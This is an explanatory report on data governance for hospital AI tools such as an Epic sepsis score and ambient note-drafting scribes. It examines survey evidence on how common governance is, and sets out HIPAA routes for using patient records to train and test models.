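# Data governance for healthcare AI: why organisations call it critical and seldom have it in place

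## What data governance for clinical AI is

Data governance is the set of rules, roles and checks that determine how an organisation defines, accesses, uses and shares its data, and how it keeps them fit for use. In a hospital the data are mostly patient records, including diagnoses, laboratory results, drug charts, nurses' observations and letters. Hospitals had rules for such records long before they had artificial intelligence (AI). AI tools make those rules more important, because a model draws on thousands of records at once and nobody reads each entry first.

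Definitions of data governance differ in emphasis and purpose. AHIMA's *Healthcare Data Governance* (2022), a practice guide from the US association of health information managers, focuses on procedures that keep data available, intact, secure and usable. *Exploring Literature on Data Governance in the Health Care of Older Persons* (2025), a research review, stresses who has the right to make decisions about data and who is accountable for them. According to *European Health Data Space*, campaigners for patients' rights often use the term to mean that each person has strict control over their own data, while others use it to mean making the best use of a valuable resource. A hospital that runs AI tools needs some of both, because it has to refuse certain uses of data and make the permitted ones reliable.

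### AI governance, security and compliance

AI governance covers choosing, testing, approving, monitoring and withdrawing AI tools, and data governance is one part of it. Information security protects data from intruders and unauthorised staff and keeps systems running. Legal compliance means meeting the requirements of laws and contracts, which in the United States include HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A hospital can have an AI committee, sound security and no compliance problems, and still have nobody who decides what its data mean.

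Suppose a hospital encrypts its systems, logs who opens each record and has a signed contract with every vendor. It has also bought a score that warns of sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection, and its AI committee wants to know how many cases the score catches. The quality office counts sepsis by the rule behind Medicare's quality reporting, the infection team uses a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the vendor trained the model on Sepsis-3, a definition common in research. Each count is correct by its own rule, and neither the lawyers nor the security team has any reason to prefer one. The hospital has nobody with the authority to choose a definition for this purpose, and no record of such a choice.

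The three definitions can give very different case counts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied versions of them to the same 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, the CDC definition 3,881 and the Medicare-based one 2,366. The model's scores also varied. Its ability to rank patients with sepsis above patients without it scored 0.94 under the Medicare-based definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a measure that weighs how many alarms are correct, the model did best under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition finds more cases. A committee could therefore rate the tool higher or lower depending on the definition it picked, perhaps without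 noticing that it had picked one.

In AHIMA's scheme, a data steward, the named person responsible for the meaning and quality of a set of data, would make the choice. If departments disagreed, a senior "data trustee" would decide. AHIMA also advises organisations to make such decisions at the lowest level possible, so most should never reach an executive committee.

### How many hospitals use AI

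Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 non-federal acute care hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 information technology survey, weighted to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Predictive AI, which outputs a risk score or class, was used by 69%, and generative AI, which produces text or other content, by 77%. Hospitals that reported at least one of the 16 listed uses reported about nine on average, so the typical adopter has several tools to govern.

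The 77% figure for generative AI is more than double the figure for 2024, but the two count different things. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), the source of the 2024 figure, covers only generative AI built into the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps its patient records. The 77% also includes tools that run outside the EHR, which 68% of hospitals had in 2025. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into the EHR rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. This was slightly more than hospitals had planned, as another 24.7% had said in the 2024 survey that they would start within twelve months.

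One informed person answered for each hospital, and a "yes" may mean one ward or every ward. About 55% of the hospitals responded. Weighting corrects for differences in size, ownership and region, but not for any greater interest in technology among those who replied. Even allowing generously for that, AI is now common in hospitals.

Drafting notes from recorded consultations was the most common use (73%), followed by predicting how inpatients will progress or what risks they face (70%), for which the survey form gives sepsis as an example. The two kinds of tool have quite different data requirements.

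### Following the data: a sepsis risk score

The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested comes from Epic, the leading US vendor of EHR software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals used the updated version in August 2025. The model gives each adult patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, based on ordinary chart data: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs given, procedures and earlier use of the hospital. The score is not a percentage, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

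Two other models that run on Epic's software show how data get from the chart to a model. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model for which the hospital copies data from the live record into a reporting database, then makes selected parts of that copy available to the model through another data platform. At six each morning, an automatic job retrieves the data for that day's outpatients and converts them into the format the model requires. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a model that predicts discharge dates. Every hour, custom reports sent data to the model in Epic's cloud, and the results went back to the patient list on the ward. At each transfer a field can go missing, arrive late or change its meaning, so someone needs to keep a record of the whole route, known as the data lineage.

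Several decisions about data come before the first alert. Staff at Mass General Brigham had to match each input the vendor specified to its local equivalent. This takes judgement, because the same label can mean different things within one organisation. AHIMA gives the example of "LOC", which stands for loss of consciousness in a clinical system and length of case in a surgical one. The staff then trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters, a secondary use of records that clinicians had made for care. They also had to decide how to interpret missing data. The model treated an empty oxygen field as meaning that the patient was breathing room air, which is sensible if nurses leave the field empty only for patients who need no oxygen, but dangerous if they also do so when they are busy.

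The alert threshold is another local decision. Wong and colleagues studied the model in four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alarms. The threshold also has to be revisited, because the model's inputs shift when a laboratory renames a test or a ward changes how it charts oxygen, even if nobody has changed the model.

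### Following the data: a tool that drafts notes

A note-drafting tool, often called an ambient scribe, works from recorded speech. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a US pilot in which clinicians confirmed that everyone present agreed to the recording, pressed a button in the EHR's phone app and talked with the patient as usual. A draft was usually ready within a minute of the recording ending. The Norwegian product in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026) sent the recording to the cloud, where one model transcribed it and large language models condensed the transcript into a draft. Some products also use material from the patient's existing record. Besides notes, they can produce letters, clinical codes and suggestions for follow-up tasks, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing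 products*.

The sepsis score mostly uses data the hospital already holds, but the scribe creates new data in up to three versions: the audio, the transcript and the note. The audio and transcript contain much more than a doctor would write down, including remarks about relatives who never agreed to a recording, as *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026) points out. Somebody has to decide which version is the official record. In one of the first US rulings on the matter, a judge in Washington treated exam-room audio as administrative material, like handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's 2026 report *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

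The first step is to give the patient a say. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) says clinicians may rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for a person's own care, but they must tell the patient at the start and switch the tool off if the patient declines. It also says the hospital should know where each copy of the data is at every stage. Once a clinician has signed off the note, the hospital can delete the audio and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

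That exception involves a conflict, because early deletion protects the patient's privacy but also destroys the only evidence anyone could later use to check the note. A hospital has to decide what to keep, for instance a small sample for a fixed period, or the vendor's default settings will apply. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (2026) cites work by Gerke and Simon that documents wide differences in how vendors retain audio, transcripts and notes.

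The hospital also has to decide whether the vendor may use the material for its own purposes. NHS England wants the hospital to determine why and how the vendor processes the data, and to make sure that the vendor uses them only for the patient's care. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a US class action in which the plaintiffs allege that Dayton Children's Hospital let its scribe vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve the vendor's products.

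The last step is checking the draft. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of them written specifically about these tools. The scribe-specific documents consistently treat generated text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it, but they are much vaguer about how thorough the review should be and where the time for it will come from. Errors missed in review may also affect more than the note. Dutta and colleagues suggest that future sepsis models could improve by using clinicians' notes, in which case a scribe's mistake would become an input to the risk score.

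### The working parts

The decisions along these two routes fall into six kinds of work:

- Permission settles whether the hospital may use particular data for a particular purpose, such as training a model on old records.
- Work on quality and lineage establishes what each item of data means, how complete it is and what happened to it on the way to the model.
- Vendor control fixes, by contract and by inspection, what an outside company may receive, keep and reuse.
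- Decision rights name the person who may say yes or no to each of these things, and who answers for it afterwards.
- Local validation tests a tool on the hospital's own patients before staff rely on it. One reason to do so is that Epic's prediction models have scored lower, and less evenly, in outside studies than in the company's own figures, as *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found.
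- Monitoring repeats the test over time and looks for drift, a change in the data or in their relation to outcomes that can make a model less accurate.

Local validation and monitoring belong equally to AI governance and data governance. An AI committee usually commissions the tests, but it cannot interpret the results until someone has decided what counts as a case of sepsis or a correct note.

### What "in place" can mean

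A hospital that reports having data governance in place may mean that it has a committee, a written policy, an enforced policy or a mature programme. The *Patient Demographic Data Quality Framework* from ONC, the US government's health IT office, helps to distinguish these. It covers only demographic data, such as names, addresses and dates of birth, but its test questions also apply to other data. At the foundational tier, a hospital should have a governance structure with assigned roles and accountability. At the next tier, governance should follow defined policies and processes. At the advanced tier, the hospital should also measure whether data quality improves and train the people involved.

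The rule about consultation recordings is an example. A hospital with a committee has a group that meets and may have discussed the recordings. A hospital with a written policy has a document that requires their deletion after sign-off. Retention is one of five areas for which AHIMA suggests a policy; the others are integrity, access, privacy and usage, and sharing. Enforcement means that someone checks the vendor's storage, finds the recordings that should have been deleted and has the power to get them removed. In a mature programme, the hospital also tracks how often deletion fails, trains staff on the rule and revises it when the product changes.

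Organisations do not always acquire the four in that order. A small hospital with one strict records manager and no committee may control its data better than a large one with a charter and a quarterly meeting. ONC lists enforcing compliance among the key functions of governance, and this is the function that matters to a patient whose voice is on the recording, because setting up a committee or writing a document does not delete it. A manager at either hospital could truthfully answer "yes" to a survey that asks only whether the organisation has data governance, so the reported share of organisations that have it depends heavily on how the question is worded.

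## What surveys show about importance and adoption

In most surveys of US hospitals, some governance is common but complete governance is rare. The gap between the two depends on what the organisers counted, and published shares of organisations with governance in place range from 16% to 98%. There is much less evidence that healthcare leaders regard data governance as critical, because most surveys that measured importance did so for AI, analytics or data in general.

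### The main surveys

The largest source is the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital information technology, which Richwine and colleagues used to measure adoption in 2025. Federal analysts used the 2024 edition to study how hospitals that run predictive AI check their models. The *Analytics & Data Management Trend Report* (2024) from CHIME, a professional body for hospital chief information officers, covers data governance in far more detail. Its figures come from the 2023 round of Most Wired, CHIME's annual survey and award scheme.

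HFMA, the US association for healthcare finance staff, and the market research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed 233 health systems, which are groups of hospitals and clinics under one management (HFMA, 2025). UPMC, a hospital group based in Pittsburgh, has run two much smaller surveys with KLAS Research, a firm that rates healthcare software. Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems struggle to put AI governance policies in place* covers the first, and UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) covers the second.

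Two other surveys asked whether organisations had data governance. One was a 2017 survey by the analytics vendor Dimensional Insight, reported by HIT Consultant. The other, by the US business school Drexel LeBow and the data software company Precisely (2024), covered many industries.

In the table, quotation marks show the organisers' exact wording. The other entries describe the question as the organisers or reporters did.

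| Survey | When | Sample and respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | April to September 2024 | 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals (51% response), usually the chief information officer; results are for the 1,587 with predictive AI | "What share of your machine learning or other predictive models have been evaluated" for bias, using local data | 74% at least a few; 57% most or all; 21% did not know |
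| American Hospital Association | As above | As above | Who is accountable for evaluating models (several answers allowed) | 66% a dedicated committee or task force; 3% none of those listed |
| CHIME, Most Wired | 2023 | Volunteers representing about 40% of US hospitals | "Which of the following are reflective of your organization's data governance effort?" | 84.8% access, privacy and security; 39.0% all systems of record; 38.1% AI |
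| HFMA and Eliciting Insights | April to June 2025 | Leaders of 233 health systems | Stage of AI governance and strategy; any AI governance; formal data policy for AI | 18% mature; about 70% of finance chiefs had some governance; over a third of AI investors had no data policy for AI |
| UPMC and KLAS, reported by Fierce Healthcare | Autumn 2023, published 2024 | 35 leaders from 34 health systems | Whether a system-wide policy deals specifically with AI use and data access | 16% yes; another 19% had broader policies that covered AI |
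| UPMC and KLAS | Published August 2026 | 27 healthcare leaders | Whether they test third-party AI tools before deployment; whether they have a dedicated data platform or environment for it | 92% test; 44% have one |
| Dimensional Insight, reported by HIT Consultant | August 2017 | 104 chief information officers and chief medical information officers | Whether the organisation has enterprise-wide data governance | 44% yes |
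| Drexel LeBow and Precisely | 2024 | 565 respondents, 8% of them in healthcare or health insurance | Whether the organisation has a data governance programme | 71% yes |

### How the definition sets the size of the gap

Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 74% had tested at least a few of their models for bias, and 57% had tested most or all of them. Such a test might check whether a model raises more false alarms for one group of patients than for another. About 5% of hospitals had tested none of their models, and 21% did not know. The share that fails to check for bias could therefore be reported as 5%, as 26% if it includes hospitals that did not know, or as 43% if it also includes those that had tested only a few models.

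Some hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for bias, which is itself a finding about governance. Either nobody had tested them, or the results went to someone other than the person answering for the hospital. The explanation may be harmless if the hospital belongs to a larger group, since the head office may do the testing, but someone at the hospital should still know that.

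The cut-off also affects how much progress the survey shows. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested any of their models for bias rose from 73% to 74%, while the share that tested most or all of them rose from 44% to 57%. If the association had asked only whether hospitals tested for bias, it would have missed nearly all of the change.

The 66% figure for dedicated committees is harder to interpret. Hospitals could tick several answers, and three-quarters did, often naming department heads or a senior executive as well. The answers do not show whether the committee can refuse a tool, or which of the people named makes the final decision.

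The results of HFMA's survey vary even more with the measure of governance. Its headline figure is that 18% of health systems had a mature AI programme. According to the survey's press release, *Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy* (2025), nearly 70% of the chief financial officers who responded had some governance structure, up from 40% in 2024. The share without governance is therefore 82% by the first measure and about 30% by the second, which covers only chief financial officers.

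In its press release, HFMA describes the 18% of health systems as having "a mature governance structure and fully formed AI strategy". In its news article, it defines a mature programme as a later-stage governance structure with a strategy that is either complete or still evolving. The share that meets the press release's description may therefore be below 18%, because the news article's definition includes health systems whose strategies are still evolving.

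The 18% figure may overstate the lack of governance, because it counts only respondents with both governance and an AI strategy. Some of the 42% with no true AI strategy may have had good governance. The 38% with a comprehensive strategy but no established governance structure are a clearer sign of missing governance than the full 82% who did not meet both requirements.

HFMA's closest measure of data governance was a question about written rules. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that more than a third of health systems with current AI investments had no formal data policy for AI use. Up to two-thirds therefore had one, but a written policy is a much easier standard to meet than mature governance, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone enforces the policies.

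The 16% in the first UPMC and KLAS survey represents about five health systems. A few leaders probably skipped the question, since 16% matches five out of 31 or 32 answers but no whole number out of 34 or 35. Even in a random sample, so few answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to about a third. Another 19% had broader policies that covered AI, so around 35% had some written rule. Many of the others were setting up committees first. One chief technology officer said an AI steering group had been in place for several months but doubted it would ever write a policy, because the technology was changing so quickly. That organisation would have counted as lacking a policy even though it had people to make decisions.

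The 16% from the first survey and the 92% from the second answer questions that have little in common, so the difference does not show a transformation in under three years. An organisation can test a product before deployment without a system-wide policy, and UPMC notes that the tests ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots and other informal approaches. A hospital that tries a tool on one ward for a month counts the same as one that runs it against thousands of past cases. The 44% with a dedicated place to test may better indicate how many can test properly, but with 27 respondents that is only eleven or twelve organisations.

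### Data governance and AI governance in the same hospitals

Most of these figures concern AI governance. CHIME's 2023 survey is useful because it measured AI governance and data governance separately in the same organisations.

Only 2.2% of participants reported no data governance efforts, and 9.3% had no data governance committee. About half had a committee that met monthly. More demanding forms of governance were less common. CHIME found that 84.8% of organisations governed data access, privacy and security, and 76.2% governed their most important systems of record, which hold the authoritative version of the data. Only 39.0% governed data from all their systems of record across the whole organisation.

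CHIME also asked participants to choose among six descriptions of their data governance programme. The fullest, which 16.9% chose, describes a programme with regular meetings at every level from the boardroom to the front line, clear leadership and a stated strategy. Another 14.1% said the chief information officer or the IT department handled data governance, with an approach that was more technical than strategic.

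For an AI tool, the 39% matters more than the 85%. HIPAA already requires US hospitals to have rules on access and privacy, but those rules do not settle questions such as which definition of sepsis to use. Such decisions affect multiple departments and systems, so they require the organisation-wide governance that most participants lacked.

AI governance was in place at 38.1% of participating organisations, almost the same share as organisation-wide data governance, but CHIME did not publish how many had both. It did report that about 54% of participants sent data from AI tools to their central data store, and that about 60% of those had AI governance. By subtraction, about one in seven of the rest did. The low overall figure in 2023 therefore partly reflects organisations that had little AI to govern. The figure has probably risen since, given the growth that HFMA found between 2024 and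 2025.

In the 2017 survey that HIT Consultant reported, 44% of the technology leaders said they had implemented data governance across the enterprise. The other 56% had incomplete processes or none, or did not know what their organisation had. Nearly half of all respondents planned to adopt data governance within a year. If they had, most hospitals would have had it well before 2023, yet CHIME's figure for all systems of record was 39%. The two surveys differ too much in wording and sample to show a trend, but CHIME's results give no sign that the 2017 plans were carried out.

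The 2026 UPMC and KLAS survey found signs of the same weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers* reports that respondents' main complaints about data quality included manual workarounds, spreadsheets and definitions that differed between teams. The organisations with these complaints were largely the same ones that reported testing their AI tools before deployment.

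The American Hospital Association's new questionnaire (2026) will not produce better national figures on data governance, because none of its 26 questions is about whether a hospital has a data governance framework or data stewards. It extends the questions on evaluation to generative AI. It also covers the share of AI tools for which a hospital has information on development, testing and use, including training data, which is the closest it comes to data lineage.

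### Whether leaders call data governance critical

The word "critical" appears often in this literature, but it does not always come from survey respondents. In HFMA's survey report, it is the writers who call internal governance and a thoughtful AI strategy critical. Fierce Healthcare describes the survey as showing a growing acknowledgement of the need for governance, but its evidence is the rise in the share of finance chiefs with some governance in place. That rise measures adoption, so it cannot also serve as the measure of importance with which adoption is compared.

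A fair comparison of importance and adoption would ask the same people about both. Several surveys have done something like this, though rarely about governance. *Current State of Healthcare Analytics* (Pennic, 2023) reports on one by HIMSS, a large membership organisation for health IT, and the analytics company Arcadia. In that survey, 90% of healthcare leaders agreed that access to quality data is critical to an organisation's performance, but organisations used only 57% of their data for business decisions. The survey had 55 respondents, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Data Utilization, Investment Lagging Among Hospitals and Health Systems*. It also doesn't show how important the leaders considered governance, since most people would agree that good data are critical without having a view on who should govern them.

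Other surveys have paired questions that are less directly about data governance. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services (2023) found that 94% of healthcare respondents saw new opportunities for personalised care in data, while 16% called their organisation mature in making decisions from data. HealthLeaders reported a survey by the consultancy Sage Growth Partners in which 83% of executives thought AI could improve clinical decisions and 13% had a clear strategy for using it in clinical care. Advisory Board (2025) reported a more closely related survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research. In that survey, 80% said that vendors' claims were hard to verify without formal governance, but the median hospital gave AI governance and safety only 4.2% of its IT quality or safety budget.

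In most of these pairs, respondents first say whether something would be good to have and then whether they have achieved it. It is easy to agree that something would be good to have, even if achieving it takes years of work. A gap would therefore appear for almost anything useful and laborious, so the gap alone does not show that hospitals neglect governance more than other things they value.

In a 2024 survey by Drexel LeBow and Precisely, 71% of respondents said their organisation had a data governance programme, up from 60% in 2023, according to Think Digital Partners' *Lack of data quality and governance biggest obstacles to AI readiness* (2024). This does not fit the usual account that organisations seldom have governance in place. Precisely reports that 62% of respondents in the same survey named a lack of data governance as a top data challenge for their AI projects. If everyone answered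 both questions, at least 33% had a programme and still named a lack of governance as a challenge.

That seems believable, because a programme may exist only on paper, or cover finance data but not the data an AI project needs. The share with a programme has since reached 83%, according to Precisely's *Data Governance Turns AI Ambition into Trusted Outcomes*. The survey has limited value for hospitals because only about 45 of the 565 respondents in 2024 worked in healthcare or health insurance.

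Digital Health Insights' *2024 Digital Health Most Wired Analytics and Data Management Trends Report* (2025) notes that nearly every organisation in CHIME's survey ranked analytics and data management as an essential or high priority. Answers this uniform cannot show which hospitals will pay for the work.

Ranking questions are more revealing because they force a choice. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) asked leaders of 43 health systems to rank six goals for AI and six barriers to it. Reducing the burden on caregivers was among the top two goals for 72%, and immature AI tools were among the top two barriers for 77%. Data governance was on neither list. A hospital leader who calls data governance critical when asked about it alone might still rank it below staffing, cost or a new scanner, and none of the published results show whether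 that is the case.

### Gaps that join two populations

*Take control of healthcare AI*, a web page from Redox, which sells healthcare data integration, reports that 98% of chief information officers across industries believe AI governance is critical to the accuracy, availability and security of their data, but that only 16% of healthcare organisations have a system-wide policy for AI use. The two figures do not come from a single survey, and the page gives no source for either.

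The 16% matches the first UPMC and KLAS survey, so it probably represents about five of 34 health systems. A search did not find the survey behind the 98%. Even if both numbers are accurate, the difference between them is hard to interpret because the 98% comes from a group that includes people at banks, retailers and manufacturers. Measuring the gap within healthcare would require the share of the same 34 health systems that call governance critical. Determining whether healthcare is behind other industries would also require the share of chief information officers in those industries whose organisations have a policy.

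Redox's page also presents the 16% as a share of healthcare organisations in general, when it is a share of the survey's small sample. *Health systems lack AI governance*, from Becker's Hospital Review, described the figure correctly.

Figures often change slightly like this when other publications repeat them. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives 17% where HFMA gives 18%, a negligible difference. A change in wording can matter more because it can alter the finding itself. Pennic's summary of the HIMSS and Arcadia survey reports that 57% of organisations use data for decisions, whereas HealthITAnalytics reports that organisations use 57% of their data.

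Accounts of a 2026 survey by Eliciting Insights also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of health systems are using at least one AI application. HIMSS's *The CEO’s Guide to AI Governance in Healthcare* gives 75% as the share that are using one or planning to. The gap between adoption and governance can't be reliably calculated from this figure without knowing which description is right.

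Surveys also differ in the units they count. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) found that 8% of responding states, or four national governments out of 50, had an AI strategy specifically for health. Many more had general AI strategies that apply across sectors. Comparing the 8% with HFMA's 18% does not show that Europe lags behind the United States, because the 8% does not measure what European hospitals do.

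### The HIMSS figures of 78% and 23%

Showing that healthcare organisations call data governance critical but seldom have it requires a survey that asks the same organisations about both. Figures attributed to HIMSS seem to meet this requirement: in 2023, 78% of healthcare organisations reportedly rated data governance as the most critical success factor for sustainable AI development, while only 23% had comprehensive governance frameworks. The figures are cited to a HIMSS report called *State of Healthcare Data Governance*, without a sample size, fieldwork date or question wording.

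Searches have not found that report, but they do turn up other HIMSS surveys from the same year. HIMSS (2024) surveyed 229 cybersecurity professionals, and the survey with Arcadia covered analytics platforms. Neither was about data governance, though someone may have misremembered one of them, since Arcadia's 90% figure for access to quality data sounds similar.

The 78% figure would be surprising even with a source, because it would mean that more than three-quarters of organisations agreed on a single most critical factor. In the ranking by Poon and colleagues, the most popular goal reached 72% only when first and second choices were combined. The missing report may exist but not be public, and the two figures deserve no weight until someone produces it. It is still reasonable to infer that leaders say they value data and worry about governance, and that many of their organisations have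 only part of that governance in place.

### How far to trust the samples

The American Hospital Association's survey has the best sample. It invites every US hospital, and federal analysts weight the answers. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, down from 58% the year before. The survey's main hidden weakness is that hospitals in the same group often share tools and policies, so the 1,587 hospitals behind the bias figures represent a smaller number of independent choices. Among for-profit hospitals that used predictive AI, the share with self-developed models fell from 83% to 43% in a single year. That looks more like a few head offices changing their approach, or how they filled in the form, than like many separate decisions.

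Bias testing also varies widely by type of hospital. In 2024, 62% of AI-using hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested most or all of their predictive models for bias, compared with 31% of independent AI-using hospitals. Surveys of health systems tend to miss independent hospitals, so they probably make governance look more common than it is nationally.

Poon and colleagues' survey was small, but they reported enough detail for readers to judge how representative it was. They invited all 67 members of a collaborative of non-profit health systems and received complete answers from 64%. Those that answered were similar to those that did not, except in revenue. They also reported that mid-sized systems were overrepresented compared with the country as a whole. HFMA's press release gives neither a response rate nor a comparison of this kind. With 233 health systems, the 18% has a sampling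 error of about five points either way, but who chose to reply is a larger source of uncertainty. HFMA drew its respondents from its own members, and finance chiefs may know more about spending on AI than about who maintains the data.

Most Wired is a large survey, but its answers count towards an award. The section on analytics and data management, which includes the governance questions, makes up about 14% of the score. Participation is voluntary and the sample is not random, according to TechTarget's report on the 2024 round, although CHIME calls the participants representative of the whole US healthcare system. Organisations that are proud of their technology are more likely to enter, and entrants have a reason to say they have governance in place. The 39% figure for organisation-wide data governance is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Later rounds are hard to compare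 with it because by 2025 the participants included organisations from Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the United Kingdom, according to KLAS Research.

All of these surveys rely on what organisations report about themselves, usually through an executive, and less senior staff may see something different. In a 2026 survey of clinicians, Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* found that 35% knew of guidelines for validating the accuracy of AI output, and 22% said their organisation had a policy on how responsibilities divide between clinicians and AI tools. Some of the others may work at organisations that have such policies but haven't told them, and a policy a doctor doesn't know about is little help in deciding whether to trust a draft note.

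Many patients receive care outside hospitals, from organisations that the larger surveys leave out. Definitive Healthcare cites a 2026 poll by MGMA, the association of medical practice managers, in which 42% of medical group leaders said their organisation had a formal AI policy. Quick polls like this are a weak basis for comparison with hospitals.

Sponsors can influence a survey's result without changing any answers, because they choose the questions and the headline. UPMC's announcement that fewer than half of respondents have a dedicated testing platform also promotes Ahavi, UPMC's own platform for testing AI. HFMA and Eliciting Insights sell their full report, which includes profiles to help vendors understand how health systems make decisions, and their press release describes health systems' lack of resources as an opportunity for vendors. They could have led the release with the rise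 from 40% to nearly 70% in the share with some governance. Philips, which sponsored CHIME's report, sells data services that the report recommends. Companies that sell help with governance benefit from a large gap, but hospitals competing for an award have the opposite incentive.

The federal figures are the strongest evidence on the testing of AI models, and the 57% that test most or all models for bias is more informative than the 74% that test any. HFMA's survey is good evidence that partial AI governance spread quickly between 2024 and 2025, but weaker evidence on how much of it is mature. The UPMC and KLAS surveys are too small to support national percentages. CHIME's survey still provides the best available estimate for data governance itself. Among organisations that had volunteered to compete for a technology award, about two in five governed data across all their systems in 2023.

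## Permission to use patient data

The access and privacy rules that most hospitals already have mainly control who may open a patient's record. An AI project raises the separate question of whether the hospital may use thousands of records for purposes other than those patients' care.

### From a purpose to a decision

The decision to allow a use of patient data starts with a written statement of purpose. "Improving sepsis care with AI" is too vague, because it could mean calculating a risk score for current patients, training a new model on old records or helping a vendor build a product for other hospitals. A useful statement names the model, the patients whose records it needs, the people who will see the results and what will happen to the data afterwards.

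The hospital then has to decide whether the project is care, operations or research. Running a sepsis score to treat a current patient is care. *Research*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), defines research under US law as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Operations covers the hospital's own management. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), it includes work to assess and improve quality, provided that generalisable knowledge is not the main purpose of any resulting study.

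Two projects can use the same records and code, yet one may count as operations and the other as research. If an analyst runs the sepsis score on last year's patients to choose an alert threshold for the hospital's own wards, the work is probably operations. If the aim is to tell other hospitals how well the score performs, it is research. Aims can change, especially when the results are good enough to publish, so the hospital should record the purpose before anyone sees the results.

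Once the hospital has found a legal route, it cuts the data to what the project needs. A sepsis model needs clinical data with timestamps, but not names or telephone numbers. It may not need every patient's data, and an engineer checking that a data feed works may not need real patient data at all. British hospitals have had principles for this since 1997, when the Caldicott Committee reviewed the use of patient information in the NHS. *Prismall v Google* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), a judgment of the Court of Appeal in London, summarises them: staff should justify the purpose, use identifiable information only if absolutely necessary, use as little of it as possible and restrict access to those who need to know.

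The hospital should give access to named people for a fixed period, preferably in a workspace it controls, and log which data they use. In the United States, the log also helps the hospital meet its legal duty to give patients, on request, a list of certain disclosures of their records over the previous six years, including disclosures for research they did not authorise. For a study that involves at least 50 records, the hospital can instead list the research projects that may have received the patient's data.

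Ending a project means closing the accounts and returning or destroying the data. The hospital also needs to decide before training starts who will keep the model, because deleting the training records does not remove what the model has learned from them.

### The routes under HIPAA

HIPAA offers several routes, and the amount of outside scrutiny varies widely between them.

| Route | What the hospital needs | Example of use with AI |
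|---|---|---|
| Treatment, payment or operations | A purpose that fits the category; no authorisation from the patient | Running a sepsis score, or testing it on the hospital's own patients |
| Research with authorisation | Permission from each patient | A trial that records consultations |
| Research with a waiver | Documented approval from an ethics or privacy board | Training a model on several years of old records |
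| Limited data set | Removal of direct identifiers and a data use agreement | Sharing dated records with a university |
| De-identified data | Safe Harbor or an expert determination | Any use, because HIPAA no longer restricts the data |

Researchers may also look at records to plan a study, as long as they take no protected health information out of the hospital. Separate rules cover research on the records of people who have died.

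A waiver lets researchers use identifiable records without asking each patient. To grant one, an institutional review board (the US term for a research ethics committee) or a privacy board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. The researchers need plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and must give written assurances against reuse. The board must also find that they could not practicably do the research without the waiver, or without the protected health information.

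For many AI projects, the decision to waive consent depends on whether asking patients is practicable. A team with 250,000 past hospital encounters, about the number Mass General Brigham used to train its sepsis model, would struggle to contact every patient, since some will have moved or died. A team testing a note-drafting tool has the patient in the room and can ask, so it would have a much weaker case for a waiver, even if asking slowed the clinic down.

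The regulation reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* requires a limited data set to leave out direct identifiers. The data set can keep dates, towns and ZIP codes, so it is still protected health information. The recipient has to agree not to identify or contact anyone, to safeguard the data and to report any use outside the agreement. This route suits models that depend on when events happened.

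De-identification under Safe Harbor goes further, requiring the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier for patients and for their relatives, employers and household members. The identifiers, listed in HHS guidance, include names, record numbers, full-face photographs, voice prints and every part of a date except the year. Ages over 89 go into a single group. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

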